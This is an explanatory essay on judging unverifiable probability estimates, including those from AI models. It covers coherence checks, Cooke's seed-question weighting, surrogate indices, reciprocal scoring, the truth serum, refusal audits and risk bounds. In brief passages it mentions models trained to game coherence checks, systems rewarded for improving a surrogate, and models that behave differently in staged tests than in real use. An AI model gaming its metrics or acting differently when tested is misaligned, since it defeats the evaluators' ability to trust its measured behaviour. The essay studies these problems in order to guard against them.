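Of the ten checks, the one on conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with forecasting accuracy. It tests whether the chance a model gives A, multiplied by the chance it gives B if A happens, equals the chance it gives both. But better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. Models' errors on an ordinary exam predicted their forecasting accuracy almost as well as the ten checks together did.

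Paleka and colleagues also adjusted the forecasts of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove contradictions. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other checks. A developer who trained a model to pass these checks might therefore get coherence without accuracy. Paleka and colleagues note that always answering 50% passes three of their checks, but by their formulas it passes seven of the ten. The three it fails, however, include the two that tracked accuracy best.

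### Seed questions

Engineers and governments often need probabilities for quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how far a pollutant will spread after an accident. Roger Cooke's Classical Model is a method for deciding how much weight to give each expert's answers. It works as follows:

1. An analyst writes seed questions from the experts' own field, often about ten. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or will learn them.
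2. For every seed question and every real question, each expert gives three values. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
3. The analyst scores each expert's seed answers for statistical accuracy, which is Cooke's measure of calibration, and for information, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.
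4. The analyst multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff, and weights the others by the product.

The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If the actual shares are *sᵢ* and the expected ones *pᵢ*, the analyst computes

2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

over *N* seed questions. Statistical accuracy is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large (using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Here are two invented experts with ten seed questions each:

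| | Below the lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest value | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert E | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert F | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert F's 90% ranges missed the true answer six times out of ten. Even if F's ranges were narrow enough to give F three times E's information score, F would get less than 1% of the combined weight.

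*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and 2015. Colson and Cooke's companion paper, *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate. To test whether the weights predict performance on new questions, they set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the weighted combination on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times.

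The weighted combination won because its ranges were more informative. Its information score was about twice that of the simple average, but its statistical accuracy on the held-out questions was only about three-quarters as high. For calibration alone, weighting the experts equally would have been better.

The method assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Colson and Cooke's held-out questions were also seed questions, because people rarely learn the answers to the real ones, so their results, too, are limited evidence that performance transfers. Even among seed questions, the weights sometimes failed. In the San Diego study, the weighted combination scored 0.61 on the questions used to set the weights, compared with 0.36 for the simple average. On held-out questions, it scored less than half as well as the simple average.

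A developer could use seed questions to decide how much weight to give several models' estimates of release risk. The answers would have to be newer than the models' training data, or a model might score well from memory alone. A model could also do as well as Expert E on questions about hacking tests and recent incidents, yet underestimate the number of people who would try to cause an epidemic by a factor of a thousand.

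### Early signs of a late outcome

A town council that wants to know how a tram will affect jobs in 15 years could count visitors to the town centre after one year. In medicine, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one estimate of an action's long-term effect. The method needs an experiment that measures the action's effect on the surrogates, and separate records that link the surrogates to the long-term outcome. Suppose an experiment finds that a tram adds 1,000 daily visitors and five shops within a year. Older records show that every extra 100 daily visitors predict 15 more jobs after 15 years, and every extra shop predicts ten more. The tram's estimated effect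 is then 10 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 200 jobs.

The estimate is valid under three conditions. Towns with and without trams must be comparable at the start, as they would be on average if the researchers chose at random which towns built one. The records must come from towns where visitors and shops predict jobs the same way they do in the experiment. Finally, the tram must affect jobs only through the surrogates. More exactly, among towns with the same surrogates and the same starting characteristics, knowing which ones built a tram must not help predict jobs. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this last condition in 1989.

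If trams also drive out a factory in the eighth year by making deliveries harder, Prentice's condition fails and the estimate of 200 jobs is too high. The data can't show this, because the experiment doesn't include the late outcome and the records don't show which towns built trams.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment at four sites in California, where nine years of results were available. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and the information about who had been offered training at the other three. Using only Riverside's first six quarters of results as surrogates, they estimated an effect close to the actual nine-year effect. They recommend building a library of surrogates that have passed such tests, for use with similar programmes. Such a library would work for job training, where researchers can eventually observe many long-term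 results, but not for catastrophes caused by AI.

A treatment can also improve a surrogate while worsening the outcome it stands in for. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. It also describes a drug for severe sepsis that helped more patients recover from shock within 72 hours but raised the death rate. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* explains that this can happen even when a better surrogate generally goes with a better outcome. A model that recommended the heart drugs because it correctly predicted their effect on irregular heartbeats would have scored highly on that surrogate, even though the drugs increased deaths.

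The risk is greater if a developer rewards an AI system for improving the surrogate. A system rewarded for visitor numbers might recommend free festivals, which fill the town centre without creating lasting jobs. Scoring the system's forecasts of visitor numbers doesn't create this incentive, as long as the system can't influence the numbers.

### Scoring against other judges

Even if nobody will ever learn the answer to a question, a forecaster can be scored on how well she predicts other people's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work out the best answer does best by trying to work it out herself. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) suggests using the method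 for risks to humanity's survival.

Forecasters can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. If two of them give the same number, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. Karger and colleagues show that the lazy agreements break down if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the careful work, and everyone believes that careful work would lead them all to the same answer.

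Researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten forecasting questions about things like the weather, oil prices and Covid-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They scored some people against the outcomes and others against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and told a control group that its forecasts would not be scored.

| Median error, relative to the control group's average (lower is better) | Central forecast | Full range of forecasts |
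|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

In the study, scoring against superforecasters worked as well as scoring against outcomes for people's central forecasts, and slightly worse for the full range. But the superforecasters were competing for a prize for accurate predictions on questions that had answers. They would have no such incentive on a question that nobody can answer.

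Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, aims to make people honest about their opinions. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. An answer earns

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions, and accurate predictions earn a further reward. If 40% of reviewers call a release dangerous when the group predicted 25%, that answer earns ln(40/25), or 0.47. "Safe" earns ln(60/75), or −0.22.

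This method rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. A reviewer who believes the release is dangerous should therefore expect the others to underestimate how many agree with her, which makes "dangerous" her best answer. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that the method made people answer online surveys more honestly.

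The truth serum rewards people for saying what they sincerely believe, even if they are wrong because they all read the same misleading safety report. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. Karger and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that each forecaster's information is unbiased and that forecasters' errors are independent. If everyone's information is wrong by the same amount, each forecaster best matches the others by repeating the error.

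Shared errors are a particular concern with AI models, because developers train them on much of the same text. Suppose five models estimate the chance of a disaster at 0.1% because they learned from the same reassuring sources, but the real chance is 2%. Each correctly predicts that the others will answer 0.1%, so all five get perfect scores. A sixth model with better evidence would get the worst score if it answered 2%.

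A developer can look for shared errors on checkable questions. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 15%, the second model's agreement adds little evidence. But even if their errors are independent on checkable questions, they may not be on questions about disasters.

### Audits, staged tests and recorded predictions

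A developer can sometimes pay investigators to find a missing outcome instead of using a substitute. Checking a random sample of a model's refusals, for instance, removes the bias from censored feedback. The share checked can differ between groups of refusals, as long as the developer corrects for it. If investigators check one in ten high-risk refusals and one in 100 of the others, each high-risk refusal they check should count as ten and each of the others they check as 100.

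Suppose the model estimates that 5% of its refusals are harmful, and the developer wants to know whether the true rate is 10%. The table shows how often the audit would lead to the wrong conclusion.

| Refusals checked | Conclude that the rate is 10% if at least | Chance of error if the rate is 5% | Chance of error if the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 are harmful | 24% | 25% |
| 150 | 11 are harmful | 13% | 11% |
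| 300 | 22 are harmful | 5% | 5% |

For a 5% chance of either error, the number of checks needed is approximately

[1.645 × (√(0.05 × 0.95) + √(0.10 × 0.90)) / 0.05]² ≈ 290.

Telling a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% with the same reliability would take more than 30,000 checks.

The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every harmful request. If they miss half, a true rate of 10% will produce about 15 findings in 300 checks, the same as a true rate of 5% with none missed, and the model will appear calibrated. The developer can estimate how many they miss by mixing in requests known to be harmful, although these may be easier to recognise than real ones.

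Staged tests can provide outcomes for situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. But they show how a model would behave in real situations only if it doesn't treat tests differently from real use, and the experiments with Mythos 5 and other models give reason to doubt that.

Developers can also record predictions before a release and score them afterwards. A useful prediction specifies the event, the period, the probability and the source that will be used to check it. For example, a model could give a 70% chance that users will report more than 100 cases of an agent deleting their files in the first three months, according to the developer's support records. Recording the exact wording in advance stops anyone from reinterpreting a failed prediction as a success. A model could do well on many predictions about common problems and still be badly wrong about the chance of a catastrophe.

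Sometimes making the outcome observable would cause the harm. To learn whether someone would misuse instructions for making a pathogen, a developer would have to give that person the instructions. Investigators can safely read the refused request and try to find out who sent it, but they won't learn whether the sender would have succeeded. Laboratory trials with harmless viruses avoid the danger, but researchers have to assume that the results carry over to dangerous ones.

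### Reporting a judgment that nobody can check

If none of these methods can establish that a probability is reliable, the person or model stating it can still show what it depends on. Suppose a developer wants to put an upper limit on the risk that someone will use a new model to cause a disaster within a year:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 100 groups try | Opinion, and records of attempts that somebody detected |
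| At most 1 in 50 of them gets past the safeguards | Tests by hired attackers |
| At most 1 in 100 of those that get past causes a disaster | Opinion |

The expected number of disasters is at most 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02. The chance of at least one disaster can't exceed the expected number, so it is at most 2%, even if the groups help each other. If 1,000 groups might try, the limit would be 20%.

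The limit is valid only if the assumptions are true. If they might be false, the risk is at most 2% plus the chance that at least one of them is false. If that chance is 10%, the argument shows only that the risk is below 12%. For the same reason, an argument with a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake can't by itself show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, however small the calculated risk is. The actual risk may be far lower, but showing that would take other evidence.

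A wide range for the risk of disaster may still be enough for a decision. Suppose a delay would eliminate the risk, and a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as the delay. Then releasing the model now is worthwhile only if the risk is below 1 in 10,000. If the whole range is on one side of that figure, a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision.

If the range includes 1 in 10,000, the developer can look for options that depend less on the estimate. It could first release the model to a small group of customers and commit to withdrawing it if the safeguards' measured failure rate rises above a stated level. It could not withdraw the model after publishing the weights, because people could keep their copies. The council could run buses along the proposed tram route for two years before laying any track. The drawback of such options is that people who would have benefited from a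 release or a tram have to wait.

The main objection to stating a number is that readers may mistake it for a measurement. People who quote "0.1% to 2%" may leave out the assumptions, and perhaps the upper end of the range. Someone with very little evidence might therefore prefer to say only that the risk is "low".

Calling a risk "low" to avoid false precision does more harm than good, because the word can hide large disagreements. In the laboratory trial, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak at least 200 times as high as another quarter did, yet many in both groups might have called it "low". A developer that releases a model acts as though the risk is acceptable, whether or not it gives a number. If it does give one, other people can check whether the number is consistent with the developer's other estimates and justifies the decision. The developer can reduce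 the danger of false precision by stating next to the number whether anyone has ever scored the judge on questions of that kind.
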